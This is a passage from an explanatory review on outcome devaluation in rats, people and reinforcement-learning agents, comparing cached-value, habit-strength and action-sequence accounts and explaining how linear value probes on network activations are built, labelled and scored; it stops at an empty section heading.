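# Probing trained networks for value representations to tell habit accounts apart

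## What a devaluation test shows and what it leaves open

Outcome devaluation is a procedure from animal psychology that tests whether an individual performs an action for the sake of its outcome. The experimenter teaches the action with a reward, makes the reward worthless without letting the individual repeat the action, and then checks whether the individual still performs it. If so, psychologists have usually called the action a habit. Neural networks that learn from reward can also persist with an action after its reward has lost its value, for at least three possible reasons. The network may use a stored value that is out of date, repeat the action without using any value, or run a stored sequence of actions to the end. Behaviour is often consistent with all three, but researchers can also look for evidence inside the network, because they can record every number it computes and alter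 any of them.

### Policies, values and activations

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. An agent's *policy* maps what it observes to the probabilities of its actions; in the systems discussed here, a neural network computes this mapping. *Reward* is a number the agent receives for reaching a situation, say +1 for food. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions of two kinds of value based on reward. The *state value*, V(s), is the reward an agent can expect from situation s onward if it keeps following its policy. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the reward it can expect after taking action a in that situation. Both usually discount later reward, multiplying it by a factor γ (below 1) for each step of delay.

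Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Turning right brings sugar water worth 0.6 at once. Turning left brings a food pellet worth 1, but one step later, so with γ = 0.9 the action values are Q(fork, left) = 0.9 and Q(fork, right) = 0.6. If the policy turns left 80% of the time, the state value is the average of the two, weighted by how often the agent makes each turn: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. If the pellet then becomes worthless, the value of turning left falls from 0.9 to 0, and an agent that still turns left 80% of the time can expect only 0.12. The policy consists only of the two probabilities, 80% and 20%, which don't show whether the network computed 0.9, or any value at all, before it turned.

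Researchers look at the network's *activations*, the numbers its inner layers compute while processing an input. They train a *probe*, a small and often linear model, to predict a quantity such as V(s) from those activations. In an *intervention*, they change the activations during a run and check whether behaviour changes too. Steering adds a vector to the activations, and ablation removes part of them, for example by setting it to zero.

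### The rats and the lever

The devaluation test is much older than these tools. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind of food independently of the lever, on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation with the first food in another. The experimenters then made one group averse to the earned food and a control group averse to the free food. The usual way to devalue a food like this is to inject lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after the rats eat it. When the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving food, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

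The control group rules out a general loss of appetite as the explanation for the gap. Rats in both groups had acquired an aversion to something they ate during the experiment, and follow-up tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed in whether the food they had learned to avoid was the one the lever had produced.

Leaving the food out of the final test matters just as much. If the lever still delivered pellets, their now disgusting taste could punish pressing directly, and the rat would press less even if it had never learned which food the lever delivered. With no food in the test, a drop in pressing has to come from combining two things the rat learned at different times: that the lever brings this food, and that this food is now bad. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) state the same two requirements in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and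 Habits*. The individual must know which outcome the action produces, and must be able to judge that outcome by its current needs and use the judgement in deciding whether to act. Psychologists call action that meets both requirements goal-directed. Because rats also stop pressing when no food comes, the test has to compare pressing for devalued food with pressing for still-valued food, rather than measure the raw decline.

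In 1982, Adams varied the amount of training. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500. After devaluation, the first group pressed less, as in the earlier work, but the heavily trained rats pressed just as much whether or not the food had been devalued. The natural interpretation was that repetition had built a direct link from stimulus to response, so that the sight of the lever now triggered the press without any thought of the food. For the next forty years, researchers therefore treated continued pressing after devaluation as the laboratory sign of habit.

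### Why a missing effect is hard to read

Reduced pressing is more informative than continued pressing, because it is hard to explain without some knowledge of what the lever produces. Continued pressing is a null result, and many things besides habit can produce one. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues raise this objection in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*. An animal may be confused, may not yet have learned which action leads to which food, or may be trying things out because the rewards have stopped. Small samples add to the problem, since an underpowered study will often miss a real difference. A longer window of analysis can also make a goal-directed animal look habitual, because the gap between valued and devalued responding is often widest at the start and shrinks as all responding dies away.

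Rats may also need to taste the food again before they act on its new value. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever or the reverse, for a sugar solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride straight after the sugar session, and half received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sugar. When tested without sugar, the rats injected straight away performed less of the second action, the one next to the reward, but the first action showed no effect. An experimenter who had measured only the first action would have recorded a habit. In a second experiment, every rat was injected straight away, and those then allowed to taste the sugar again cut back on the first action too. Because all the rats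 had the same training, this difference came from tasting the sugar again, not from habit.

The individual may also still want the outcome, or want something else the action brings. Watson and colleagues discuss an example from the psychologist Jan De Houwer, in which regular cinema-goers who eat stale popcorn might do so from habit or because they believe that popcorn of any quality completes an evening at the cinema. Watson and colleagues do not accept that all action is goal-directed, and they point to everyday slips such as driving to work on a Saturday when one meant to visit a friend. But they concede that direct evidence for stimulus–response links is scarce. Most of it is residual pressing after devaluation, and whether that pressing reflects habit is in dispute.

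A devaluation test can also miss a habit, because a rat that notices a change between training and test may start to deliberate and so conceal the habit that training built. Results like those of Adams also depend on the set-up, even in rats. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods tend to stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train, and other laboratories have had trouble repeating the effect of overtraining with the type of reward schedule Adams used.

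The difficulty is greater with people. A 2009 study found that three days of training made participants less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits by extra training, twice by copying the 2009 task, and failed each time. In one of the other attempts, students pressed a pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist, and the experimenters devalued the outcome by disconnecting the electrodes on one side. Students with 33 practice trials per signal were no more likely to keep pressing for the disconnected wrist than students with two. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that the other classic test of habit, which reverses the relation between action and reward so that responding now prevents the reward, does no better.

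In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that for many people who keep responding after devaluation, the outcome had never lost its value. Earlier experiments had devalued a snack by feeding participants until they were full, but participants could take their winnings home and eat them later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that counted as money, and after training announced that one of the two would now cost money. Of 107 participants, 71 fell into a clearly sensitive group, and most of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. Extra training did not weaken the effect of devaluation; if anything, the sensitive share was larger after three days (40 of 52 people) than after one (31 of 55). Participants who changed their behaviour least also tended to rate the devalued picture as more pleasant.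 The correlation between the success of the devaluation and the change in behaviour was 0.32, and the team found similar correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed two earlier data sets. These correlations are modest, so failed devaluation probably accounts for only part of the apparent habit. Sorting individuals by a single score can also misclassify them. Some participants who never pressed for the devalued picture landed in the "insensitive" group because they had pressed so little during training that their score could hardly change.

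People may still have habits but override them when they have time to think. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training, then forced them to respond at a fixed moment, with between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare. One group had to relearn which response went with which picture. Its members often gave the old response when they had the least time to prepare, and did so about 28 percentage points less often when they had the most. The other group took a devaluation test, in which time pressure revealed far less habitual responding. Even with the least time, participants withheld about 83% of responses for the devalued outcome. Participants with poorer memory of which picture led to which outcome tended to discriminate less between valued and devalued outcomes. Rafei and colleagues point out that insensitivity to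 devaluation can come from a strong habit or from weak goal-directed control, and that the test cannot distinguish between them.

Some newer tasks report effects of overtraining. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, heavily trained participants favoured the more practised behaviour when they answered within about half a second to a second, but this bias had largely gone by three seconds. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* attributes earlier failures partly to short, massed training in laboratories unlike everyday settings. But the various tests may not all measure the same thing. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, ran six habit tasks with the same participants and found no evidence that the different measures of habit overlapped.

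### Trained networks that keep an earlier preference

Testing a network avoids some of these problems. Researchers can freeze its weights, the parameters that training adjusts, so that the network learns nothing from the missing reward, and they can run as many test episodes as they need for the statistics. But the network may still never have linked the action to its outcome, or the devaluation may have changed nothing in it.

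Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give an idea of how much one can learn about trained networks from their choices alone. They trained agents to walk through small mazes to an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of +1, and any step that did not reach it gave −0.1. Twelve agents learned a single goal. Brown and Young then trained copies of them on a new goal, giving 108 agents for the main analysis. They tested each agent in mazes that held two objects, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Many of the pairs included colours or shapes that the agent had never encountered.

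For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining quarter with 89.73% accuracy, although the training did not require such consistent choices. Features of the first goal kept an elevated score after the second stage, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals did share a feature, that feature's score rose further and the new feature's score rose less than it otherwise would have. Each training history had only one random seed, and all the agents had the same network design and learning algorithm, so how far these results extend to other systems is an open question.

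The surviving preference does not show that the agents had formed a habit, because the second stage was not a devaluation. The agents kept acting and collecting reward throughout it, so training could reshape their tendencies directly, which a devaluation test prevents. The second stage also did not lower the value of the first goal. In these runs, the second-stage mazes held only the current goal object, so an agent that had learned to fetch red crosses and was now learning to fetch black rings never received any sign that red crosses no longer earned reward. Its later walks towards red crosses therefore do not show that it ignored a change in their value.

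The scores also don't show what the network has stored. Brown and Young call them values, but they are summaries of the network's choices, not V or Q. They are calculated by a method borrowed from chess ratings, which predict who will win without describing how anyone plays. The same scores could come from a network that estimated the reward for reaching each object, or from one that estimated no reward and had only a graded tendency to walk towards crosses.

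## Cached values, habit strengths and action sequences: what each account stores

Animal learning researchers have turned each of the three explanations of persistence into a learning rule. Each rule specifies which events change the stored quantity, and so explains why an agent might keep acting after the outcome has lost its value.

The alternative to all three is planning. A planning agent stores where its actions lead and how much reward it finds there, and uses this knowledge to calculate an action's value when it has to choose. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the example of an agent that expects an action to lead to a state with 40% probability, and expects a reward of 10 there. That possibility adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the action's value. If the agent learns, without repeating the action, that the state no longer brings any reward, its next calculation gives 0 for that possibility.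 A value calculated this way is a *prospective value*. The literature calls planning *model-based* because it relies on a model of the environment, and calls methods without one *model-free*.

### Cached values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain has both a planning system, which depends on the prefrontal cortex, and a simpler one, which depends on the dorsolateral striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. Planning makes flexible use of experience but takes a lot of computation. The simpler system avoids the work by looking up a *cached value*, a running estimate of the reward that has followed an action in the past. When the two systems disagree, the one with the more certain estimate takes control. In its simplest form, the rule for updating a cached value is

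Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward that follows action a in situation s, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value the agent has stored for any action in the next situation, s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, scales each adjustment. The expression in brackets is the *reward prediction error*, the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. The rule changes Q(s,a) only when the agent takes action a in situation s.

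At the fork described earlier, the cached value is 0.9 for turning left, towards the pellet, and 0.6 for turning right. Suppose an experimenter places the agent beside the pellet several times, so that it learns that the pellet is now worthless. The cached value of eating the pellet falls towards 0, but the value of turning left stays at 0.9 because the agent has not turned left during this training. Back at the fork, the agent still prefers left, whereas a planning agent would turn right. The value of turning left falls only when the agent turns left again. If eating the pellet has a value of 0 and α is 0.1, one left turn lowers the value of turning left to 0.81, and four lower it below 0.6, the value of turning right.

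A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so its values are less separate than those in a table. Training the network beside the pellet could also shift its value for turning left. A researcher who devalues an outcome by further training therefore has to check whether the value at the fork also changed.

Cached values explain why rats can ignore devaluation, but they less easily explain why rats can also ignore a change in what an action does. Dezfouli and Balleine (2012), in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, illustrate the problem with 32 rats that pressed a lever for sugar solution, half earning 120 deliveries and half earning 360. The experimenters then let some rats fill up on sugar and others on their usual chow. As in Adams's experiment, devaluation reduced pressing only after moderate training. Next, the experimenters delivered the sugar for free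 every ten seconds, but made each press postpone it by ten seconds. Compared with rats that received sugar at the same times whatever they did, moderately trained rats learned to hold back, but heavily trained rats did not. Unlike in a devaluation test, the rats could learn from experience that pressing delayed the sugar and waiting brought it, so prediction errors should have lowered the cached value of pressing.

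One reply is that long training in a stable environment slows learning. Dezfouli and Balleine object that slow learning cannot explain the devaluation result, because the rats get no feedback to learn from during the devaluation test. But in the cached-value account, the stored value is enough to explain that result. With an added assumption about learning rates, the account can therefore accommodate both results, and Dezfouli and Balleine allow that some version of it might succeed.

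### Habit strengths

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, built a model of the older idea that habits are direct links from stimulus to response. Their agent strengthens whatever action it has just taken:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [c − H(s,a)]

H(s,a) is the *habit strength* of action a in situation s. The number c is 1 if the agent took that action and 0 if it took a different one there. Reward doesn't appear in the rule. Over time, H(s,a) comes to reflect how often the agent has recently chosen a in s, so an action it takes on 80% of its visits will have a strength of around 0.8.

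The model also contains a goal-directed system that estimates reward, and the agent acts on a weighted combination of the two. The habit system learns from every action, including those the goal-directed system selected, so an action that began as a way to get reward can continue through repetition. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, simulates this. Action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the probabilities swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed values favour B soon after the swap, but the habit strengths favour A until the agent has been choosing B consistently for some time. The agent can switch to B because the weight on the goal-directed system, which fell while the habit was forming, rises again when the habitual action stops producing reward.

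Miller, Ludvig and colleagues group cached values with planning because both estimate reward. They cite brain studies in which the signals for cached and planned values largely overlap, mostly in regions that support goal-directed action. If habits were based on cached values, we would expect to find cached-value signals in the regions that support habits. This argument is about brains, so an artificial network could still persist with an action because of an outdated cached value.

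Cached values and habit strengths are easy to confuse because they can grow identically during training. Suppose both start at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and an agent takes the same action 20 times in the same situation, each time receiving a reward of 1 and starting again. Each repetition closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so both quantities reach 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.878. With a reward of 0.5, the cached value reaches only 0.439, but the habit strength still reaches 0.878. To tell them apart, an experimenter must vary the size of the reward separately from the number of repetitions. Ordinary training doesn't do this, because agents tend to repeat the actions that bring the most reward.

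When reward and number of repetitions both vary, cached value and habit strength can rank two actions in opposite orders. If the agent takes another action six times in a different situation, for a reward of 1, that action's cached value and habit strength will both be 0.469. Its cached value is slightly higher than that of the action the agent took 20 times for 0.5, but its habit strength is much lower.

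Suppose an agent has repeated an action 20 times for a reward of 1, bringing both its cached value and its habit strength to 0.878. If the outcome's worth then drops to zero while the agent has no chance to act, neither rule applies, so both numbers stay the same and the agent persists on either account. If it could then act and experience the worthless outcome, 20 more repetitions would lower the cached value to 0.107 and raise the habit strength to 0.985. Devaluation tests prevent this by withholding the outcome. An animal that keeps learning during the test will still lower its cached value when no food comes, but by the same amount whether or not the experimenter has devalued the food.

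Nebe and colleagues separated reward from repetition in people. In one task, they varied how much reward an option brought independently of how often participants chose it during training. In another, participants chose as instructed and received no external reward. The more often participants had chosen an option in training, the stronger their habit was at test, and Nebe and colleagues conclude that habits may form without external reward. Pauli and colleagues, in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, describe another possibility, in which habit strength results from both repetition and reward, and learning from reward slows down as the environment proves stable.

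### Learning from reward without estimating it

Many neural networks learn in a way that fits neither rule. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely after it brings reward, and they need not estimate how much reward to expect. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the agent has a preference θ(a) for each action and converts its preferences into probabilities:

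π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b)

The sum runs over all available actions. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the agent changes its preference for that action by

θ(a) ← θ(a) + α r [1 − π(a)]

and lowers its preference for every other action b by α r π(b). The change is large when the reward is large or the action was improbable, and zero when there is no reward.

Suppose the agent has two actions, starts with a probability of 50% for each, and happens to take the same one 20 times. With α = 0.1, the probability of that action rises to 79% if the reward is 1 and to 69% if it is 0.5. But 40 repetitions with a reward of 0.5 also raise it to 79%, so nobody could tell from this preference alone whether the agent received a large reward or repeated the action more often for a small one. Given enough repetitions, any positive reward pushes the probability towards 100%, whereas a cached value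 settles at the size of the reward.

| What the agent experiences | Cached value | Habit strength | Probability under policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 repetitions, reward 1 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 79% |
| 20 repetitions, reward 0.5 | 0.439 | 0.878 | 69% |
| 40 repetitions, reward 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.985 | 79% |
| 20 repetitions, no reward | 0 | 0.878 | 50% |
| 20 repetitions, reward 1, then devaluation without acting | 0.878 | 0.878 | 79% |

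Bennett, Niv and Langdon described policy-gradient learning as value-free in 2021, but the term can cause confusion because it also fits habit strengths. In both cases the agent stores no estimate of reward, but habit strengths also grow through repetition alone, whether or not the action is rewarded. Showing that a network holds no reward estimate is therefore not enough to show that repetition by itself strengthened the action. That would require evidence that unrewarded repetitions strengthen it too.

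In practice, many policy-gradient systems learn to estimate reward. They train a *critic*, a second part that estimates the state value V(s), and use it to measure whether a result was better or worse than expected. The policy, here called the *actor*, can choose actions without using the critic's output, so the network can contain an accurate estimate of reward that has no influence on what it does next.

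Some animal learning also looks more like policy adjustment than value estimation. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compares two models of how nine mice learned to prepare for and collect a reward. One model learned values, and the other was a REINFORCE-type model with the same number of adjustable parameters. The REINFORCE model fitted the behaviour significantly better, though a different value-learning model might have done better than the one tested.

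### A teaching signal for repetition in mice

The habit-strength rule requires its own error signal, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it had predicted that action. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for this *action prediction error* in mice. They recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger best known for signalling reward prediction errors, in the tail of the striatum, at the back, and in the ventral striatum.

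A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port, where it heard a burst of overlapping tones. To earn a reward, it had to choose the left or right port depending on whether most of the tones were low or high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to reward. This signal shrank as the mouse learned which way to go for each sound, and changes in speed or turning angle could not account for most of the decline. The signal was also smaller when the mouse had just made the same response to the same sound, and it grew when the experimenters replaced the familiar sound with white noise, which gave the mouse less basis for predicting its own movement. An unexpectedly large or small reward did not significantly change dopamine in the tail, while dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like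 a reward prediction error.

Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain as the mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice developed a bias towards the opposite side. They showed no bias on the stimulated trials, so the extra dopamine seems to have affected learning rather than simply pushing them to one side. Triggering dopamine in the tail at the outcome had no significant effect, and neither did triggering it in the ventral striatum at the choice.

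In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, an agent with only a repetition system never learned the task, because it started by choosing at random and kept doing so. Adding this system to one that learned from reward made the agent learn faster than it did with the reward system alone. The mice showed a similar progression. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and the effects began to grow consistently only after the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

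These results are strong evidence for a teaching signal that works through repetition, and they suggest how an action can pass from reward-based control to habit. They are less informative about devaluation. According to models of habit, associations learned this way should not change when the outcome's worth does, but the experiments tested how mice learn and perform the sound task, not whether they persist once its reward is worthless. The same brain region also responds to threats such as loud sounds, and it is not known how the two signals work together. As Greenstreet and colleagues point out, the mice mostly repeated actions that had been rewarded, so the associations reflect long-term value even though reward did not strengthen them directly. A probe trained to predict reward could therefore succeed by reading habit strengths rather than stored values.

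### Action sequences

In Dezfouli and Balleine's account, the agent still plans, but with larger units. An agent that has often performed two actions in the same order can store them as a single option, an *action sequence* or chunk. Once it starts the chunk, it performs the second action without checking what state the first led to.

Whether a chunk is worth forming depends on its costs and benefits. The loss from always following action a with action a′ is

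C(s,a,a′) = E[Q(s′,a′) − V(s′)]

Here s′ is a situation that action a may lead to, V(s′) is the value of the best action there, and E is the average over all such situations. C is zero if a′ is always the best next action and negative otherwise. If a chunk saves τ units of time and the agent earns an average reward of R̄ per unit, the saving is worth R̄τ. The agent forms the chunk when −C < R̄τ.

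Suppose that pressing a lever leads equally often to a light or a tone. After the light, the best action is to enter the food magazine, the compartment where food arrives. After the tone, entering the magazine brings one drop of juice, but another action brings two. A chunk that always follows the lever press with entering the magazine therefore loses half a drop on average. In one of their simulations, Dezfouli and Balleine allow 0.4 seconds for a planned choice and 0.1 seconds for a step within a chunk, so the chunk saves 0.3 seconds. An agent earning one drop a second would gain only 0.3 drops in the time saved, so it should keep choosing step by step. An agent earning two drops a second would gain 0.6 and should form the chunk.

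The agent estimates C from its prediction errors, which the model uses to help assemble sequences, not to store a value for each action. Once a chunk forms, the agent stops evaluating the actions inside it, so it produces no prediction errors there and C stays fixed. Only the average reward, R̄, can still change. If the chunk stops earning reward, R̄ gradually falls until the value of the time saved no longer exceeds C, and the chunk breaks up.

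The effect of devaluation should therefore depend on where the outcome occurs relative to the chunk. The agent still plans when it decides whether to start a chunk, and it takes into account the situation in which the chunk ends. If an outcome at the end becomes worthless, the agent should immediately become less likely to start the chunk. Dezfouli and Balleine cite an experiment in which rats learned two responses in both orders, with each order earning a different food. When the experimenters devalued one food, the rats performed that food's sequence less often. Actions outside any chunk should also adjust immediately. But if an outcome inside the chunk loses its value, the agent should continue through the sequence, because neither the decision to start nor the later steps take the change into account. An agent placed halfway through the sequence should choose flexibly again, because it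 can start the chunk only from the situation in which it learned to do so.

This seems to conflict with the lever-pressing experiments, where food appears to come at the end. Dezfouli and Balleine answer that the rat's behaviour is circular: it presses the lever, enters the magazine, eats, and returns to the lever. With practice, "enter the magazine, then press" becomes a chunk, with the food arriving in the middle. Each visit to the magazine then triggers the next press, whatever the food is worth. In their simulations, an agent that had made 3,000 choices before devaluation immediately began to press less, while one that had made 9,000 kept pressing until the chunk broke up. The same mechanism makes a practised agent slow to stop when pressing delays the reward.

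Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, tested the idea in 15 people, who each completed 270 trials. The first choice on each trial usually led to a particular one of two slot machines, but on about 30% of trials it led to the other machine. Participants then chose between two arms. If they had just won and repeated their first choice, they tended to repeat their choice of arm too, even when they reached a different machine where that arm had different odds. They did not show this tendency after a different first choice, so a general liking for the arm does not explain it. A stored pair of actions would explain the tendency, but a cached value or habit strength stored separately for each machine would not.

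Dezfouli and colleagues also trained 20 rats heavily to press for sugar solution, made half of them averse to it, and then tested them all for ten minutes in which pressing produced no sugar. The two groups pressed at similar rates in the first five minutes, but the averse rats pressed less in the last five. The researchers had predicted this late difference, because a lack of reward should break up the action sequences. But they acknowledge that the rats may also have learned from the missing sugar that the situation had changed, so action sequences aren't the only possible explanation.

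The sequence account can also explain why rats trained on two actions tend to remain sensitive to devaluation. If the rat sometimes goes to one lever after eating and sometimes to the other, it has no fixed order to store. Supporters of cached values instead argue that choosing between two options of similar and changing value keeps the planner involved. A weakness of the 2012 model is that actions always run together once they form a chunk. Dezfouli and Balleine recognise that this may seem implausible, and suggest that the planner might sometimes interrupt a chunk.

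### When a planning agent ignores devaluation

Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, showed that an agent could persist after devaluation without any of these stores. Their simulated agent plans every choice. It also tries to work out which of several hidden contexts it is in, because the same action may lead to different results in different contexts. For each context, it learns a separate model of where its actions lead. It judges how likely a context c is by Bayes' rule:

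P(c | observations) ∝ P(c) × P(observations | c)

The observations include the surroundings, whether a lever is present, where the trial starts, and what follows each action. If the agent attributes the illness to one context and the lever to another, it can learn that the food causes illness and still plan to press the lever.

Garrett and colleagues gave the agent 30 trials of lever-press training, then 15 in which it ate pellets and became ill, mixed with 15 that exposed it to the setting without pellets. Control agents encountered pellets and illness separately. Agents that had associated pellets with illness pressed less than the controls if the illness occurred in the same surroundings as the lever training, but about as much if it occurred in different surroundings. This matches an earlier experiment with rats. The two groups can also press about equally without a change of surroundings,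 because after long training in which pellets were always pleasant, the agent may treat sudden illness as a sign of a new context.

Experimenters often check that devaluation has worked by offering the food directly. If an animal refuses the food but still presses the lever, they tend to conclude that it isn't planning. Garrett and colleagues' agent also refuses the food and presses the lever, but for a different reason. The direct food test, with pellets but no lever, resembles the trials on which the agent became ill, while the lever test resembles its original training.

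Suppose pleasant food is worth 1 and illness −3, roughly as in the simulation, and the agent averages over the contexts it considers possible. At the lever, it might assign a 90% probability to the context where pellets are pleasant. Pressing has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, so the agent presses. With pellets in front of it and no lever, it might assign that context only 20%. Eating has an expected value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2.2, so it refuses.

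The simulation undermines the inference from persistence to habit, though it doesn't show that overtrained rats reason in this way. It also complicates the search for outdated values inside a network, because this agent expects a reward at the lever, much as an agent with an old cached value would. But it calculates the expected reward afresh, from a prediction that pressing will bring a pellet and that the pellet will be good to eat.

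## Reading expected reward from a network's activations

A network that plans or acts on cached values has to estimate reward when it chooses, but one that acts on habit strengths or is partway through a stored sequence does not need to. Researchers look for the estimate with a *value probe*, which is trained to predict expected reward. Value probes are easy to build and often score well, but they can also score well on a network that never estimates reward.

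### Building a value probe

The researcher lets the agent run for many episodes and saves the activations of one layer at every step. Call these numbers h(s) for situation s. Each situation also needs a label y(s), a number that stands for the reward to expect from there. The probe is usually a linear map,

v̂(s) = w · h(s) + b

and fitting it means choosing the weights w and the constant b that make the squared differences between v̂(s) and y(s) as small as possible, often with a penalty on large weights. The vector w is the *readout direction*: the further a situation's activations lie along it, the higher the predicted value.

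The probe should be scored on episodes that were not used to fit it. Consecutive steps have similar activations and labels, so splitting the data by step puts near-copies of the training examples in the test set. The usual score, R², is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

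The simplest label is the *observed return*, the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect in that episode. On average this equals the state value, but any single return also depends on luck. For example, an agent might be in a good position half the time, with an 80% chance of winning 1, and otherwise in a bad position, with a 20% chance. The returns have a variance of 0.25, and only 0.09 of it comes from the difference between the positions. A probe that read the true value perfectly would therefore reach an R² of only 0.36, so a low score against observed returns can be due more to chance in the game than to how well the network represents value.

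The researcher can remove much of the luck by restarting the agent several times from the same situation, letting the policy finish each time, and using the mean return as the label. With eight continuations, the highest possible R² in this game rises to 0.82. The method needs an environment that can return to an exact situation, so it works easily for a computer game but not for a rat in a maze. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used it on language models in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, sampling several responses to each prompt. Their probe also took in activations from one of those responses, so they left that response's reward out of the average. Otherwise, the probe could have improved its score by detecting how that response had turned out, rather than the model's expected reward on the prompt.

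A *temporal-difference target* is r + γv̂(s′), the next reward plus the probe's own discounted prediction for the next situation. It is less affected by luck than a full return, but it includes any errors in the probe's prediction. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses this target because a probe fitted directly to the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question. If the probe learns only which kinds of question are hard, it will predict success fairly well without using any information about how an attempt is going.

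Some researchers use the output of the agent's critic as the label. The probe is then trained to predict the critic's estimate of expected reward, whether or not that estimate is accurate. These estimates can be crude. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Hista and Numca* that critics' estimates collapse to roughly a group average in standard training of language models.

Each label also depends on a policy. Observed returns measure the value of the policy that produced the runs, and sampled continuations measure the value of the policy that finishes them. A temporal-difference target estimates the value of the agent's own policy if it uses the agent's actual next steps, but the value of the best possible policy if it takes the maximum over the next actions. The difference can be large after devaluation. At the fork from the first section, once the pellet is worthless, an agent that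 still turns left 80% of the time can expect only 0.12, whereas one that always turns right can expect 0.6. A researcher who labelled the fork with the best achievable reward would be looking for 0.6 in a network whose policy earns 0.12 on average. Further training also changes the policy, so Choi and colleagues kept refitting their probe as their language model learned.

All these labels except the critic's measure the reward the policy actually earns, which may differ from the reward the network predicts. After long training in a stable environment, the two should be close. Devaluation makes them differ, so an experiment on habit needs labels for both the old and new values.

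The choice of runs also affects a probe's score. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes this problem for probes that identify which of several hidden states a task is in. A competent agent may keep the task in a few of those states, so a probe can be right most of the time by always predicting the most common one. The paper therefore measures how much of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy the probe closes. If one state accounts for 80% of the steps, an accuracy of 90% scores 0.5. The paper also fits a separate probe to random play. Value probes need the same care, because a skilled agent rarely visits situations where it can expect little reward, and a probe fitted to its runs therefore has few low values to learn from.

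### Looking for values without labels

To label activations with expected reward, a researcher must know what reward the network learned to expect. Some researchers have tried to avoid labels by searching for a direction in the activations that behaves as a value should. The idea comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which looked for a representation of truth. If a probe gives a statement a 90% probability of being true, it should give the negation 10%, and researchers can train a probe to follow this rule without labeling the statements true or false.

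Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, adapted the method to Pong. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth v to one player is worth −v to the other. They gave each network the same positions from both sides and trained a probe to output opposite values, with an extra term to keep it from outputting zero everywhere. In the late layers of the critic, the probe's output resembled the value. In the policy network, it tracked which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both also reverse when the players swap places, so they satisfy the training rule just as value does. Probes trained on the critic's outputs did recover value from the policy network, but Dumas and colleagues judged the results by eye and calculated no score. The critic was also a weak reference for value, since it rated most positions as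 even until the ball had passed a player.

For games with one player, a proposal attached to the same work requires that a probe's value for one state equal the next reward plus γ times its value for the next state. This is the temporal-difference rule again, and it still needs the true rewards. Without them, a probe that only counts down to the end of the episode could pass. In a game that gives reward only at the end, every earlier step should satisfy v(s) = γv(s′), and with γ = 0.9, readings of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 over the last three steps do so whether the agent wins or loses. The proposal also requires the trained policy to have a higher value than noisy copies of itself. This condition needs no reward, but nobody has reported whether adding it is enough to pick out value.

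### When the state gives the value away

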